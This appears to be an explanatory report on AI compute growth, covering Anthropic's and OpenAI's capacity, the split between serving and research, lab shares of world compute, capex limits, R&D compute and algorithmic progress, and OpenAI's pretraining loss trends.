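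Anthropic's largest run may have been several times bigger. Dylan Patel says that pretraining for Mythos, the company's most capable model line, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At the average efficiency of Anthropic's chips, 200 megawatts would power about 173,000 H100e, which could perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, or about half as many with 16-bit numbers. Either Mythos is an exception to Kaplan's statement or it used much less power than Patel's upper limit. Even at 200 megawatts, pretraining Mythos would have used less than half of Anthropic's compute.

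Labs can't easily put all their chips into one training run, because they would have to coordinate several sites. The extra chips also might not help. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, and Patel says that generating more attempts doesn't always improve the result.

#### Are labs moving compute from serving to research?

Dylan Patel thinks more of the new compute is going to research, and calls this a minority view. He argues that Anthropic added more compute every month of 2026 while its monthly revenue gains stopped rising, so more of that compute must have gone to research. He expects this to continue, because a lab that believes better models will earn far more later has a reason to give up some revenue now.

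The revenue evidence is indirect, because a lab can also earn less per chip when competitors cut prices or when it holds back its best models. Patel himself says that both OpenAI and Anthropic have held models back. Investors may also object to moving compute from serving to research. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of compute costs $10–15 billion a year and has brought Anthropic as much as $50 billion in annual revenue, so moving one gigawatt to research could cost it $50 billion a year in revenue.

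An older theoretical argument suggests a limit to the shift. A lab can train a smaller model for longer to reach the same quality, which reduces the compute needed to serve it. If ten times more training compute cuts serving compute to a tenth, the product of the two is constant, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes from this kind of trade-off that a lab should generally use similar amounts of compute for both. If about three times more training compute were enough for the same saving, the lab should use twice as much compute for training as for serving. But this argument concerns the compute needed to reach a given quality, and most research compute goes to experiments that may improve many later models.

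The categories also overlap. When a lab's own researchers use its models to write code, that can count as serving or as research. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, which is also what a model does when serving customers. Without a common definition, a difference of a few percentage points between two labs means little. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a standard definition of the compute that improves AI capabilities, because rules that limit such compute would need one.

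### When a lab's share stops rising

A lab's growth depends on both the world total and its share:

growth of a lab's compute = growth of the world total × growth of the lab's share

Suppose a lab uses 10% of a world total of 16 million H100e, or 1.6 million. If the total triples to 48 million and the lab's share doubles to 20%, the lab has 9.6 million, six times as many as before. If the total then triples again but the lab's share stays at 20%, the lab's compute only triples, so its growth factor halves even though the total is growing at the same rate.

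At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 3.3 gigawatts of capacity holding 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the AI compute running worldwide. If each company reaches 5.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and each new gigawatt holds about 1.1 million H100e, they will together have about 11.4 million. The world might then have 40 million running, roughly the number sold by the end of October. The two companies' share would be 29%, and their compute would have grown fourfold while the world's grew 2.5 times.

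Their share can't keep growing by a factor of 1.6 each year for long, because it would reach 46% at the end of 2027 and 73% at the end of 2028, then pass 100% during 2029. Dylan Patel similarly expects the two companies to take 40–50% of the capacity added in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable AI compute by late 2028.

Price could stop the two labs earlier. Patel says that to take 70% or more of the new capacity in 2028, they would have to pay $25–50 billion per gigawatt a year, because other companies can already earn a profit on compute at today's prices. SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google prices in that range. The labs can afford such prices only if their revenue per gigawatt keeps rising, which depends on releasing better models. Google, Amazon and Meta may also prefer to keep their chips, and much of the rest is under long contracts.

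Once the labs' share of compute levels off, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the industry's total compute does too. Epoch AI estimates that this would require capex to more than double every year. If computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, the average since 2023, capex would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7% of today's world GDP. The labs' compute growth will therefore likely slow before 2030, unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

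### What slower compute growth would mean for AI progress

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips.

One simple model shows how much experiments might matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

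speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a lab quadruples its R&D compute with the same labor, its progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45, or 1.87. If R&D compute grows only 2.5 times, the factor is 1.51. A lab whose share of world compute levels off would therefore keep speeding up, but less each year. The exponents are rough assumptions, and labor now includes AI systems, which need compute too.

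Tadepalli used the formula to reassess a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in R&D compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

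Public experiments suggest a smaller role for algorithms than Kaplan does. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. The training compute of notable models has grown much faster, by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI.

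Small experiments may miss much of the gain, however, because some methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they tested only published methods. Kaplan can compare Anthropic's unpublished methods at full scale, so his account is better evidence for 2026. But if a method works only in large runs, its benefit comes from both the compute and the algorithm, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

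### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show that a lab's total compute can be only loosely connected to its training results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, in this case OpenAI's own code.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and 14% a year later. The usual scaling laws predict that the fall in loss would slow down instead, because each further tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss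 by less.

Chip supply doesn't explain the change. OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Yet *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that its pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 (early 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the improvement in that period came from post-training. Pretraining loss then fell quickly in 2026, when world chip sales were growing no faster than before.

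Better algorithms, perhaps found with the help of AI, are one explanation for the fast decline in loss. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, offers a more ordinary one. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it had both unused research results and compute it could move into larger runs. When it fixed the problem in about March 2026, it got the gains from both at once. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up that backlog, whereas the fast decline could continue if AI-assisted research is the main cause.

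The break may also overstate how much faster the models improved. OpenAI tested them on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

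Reinforcement learning can also raise capability without changing the pretraining loss. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Someone who knew only OpenAI's chip count, or even its pretraining compute, would have missed that improvement.
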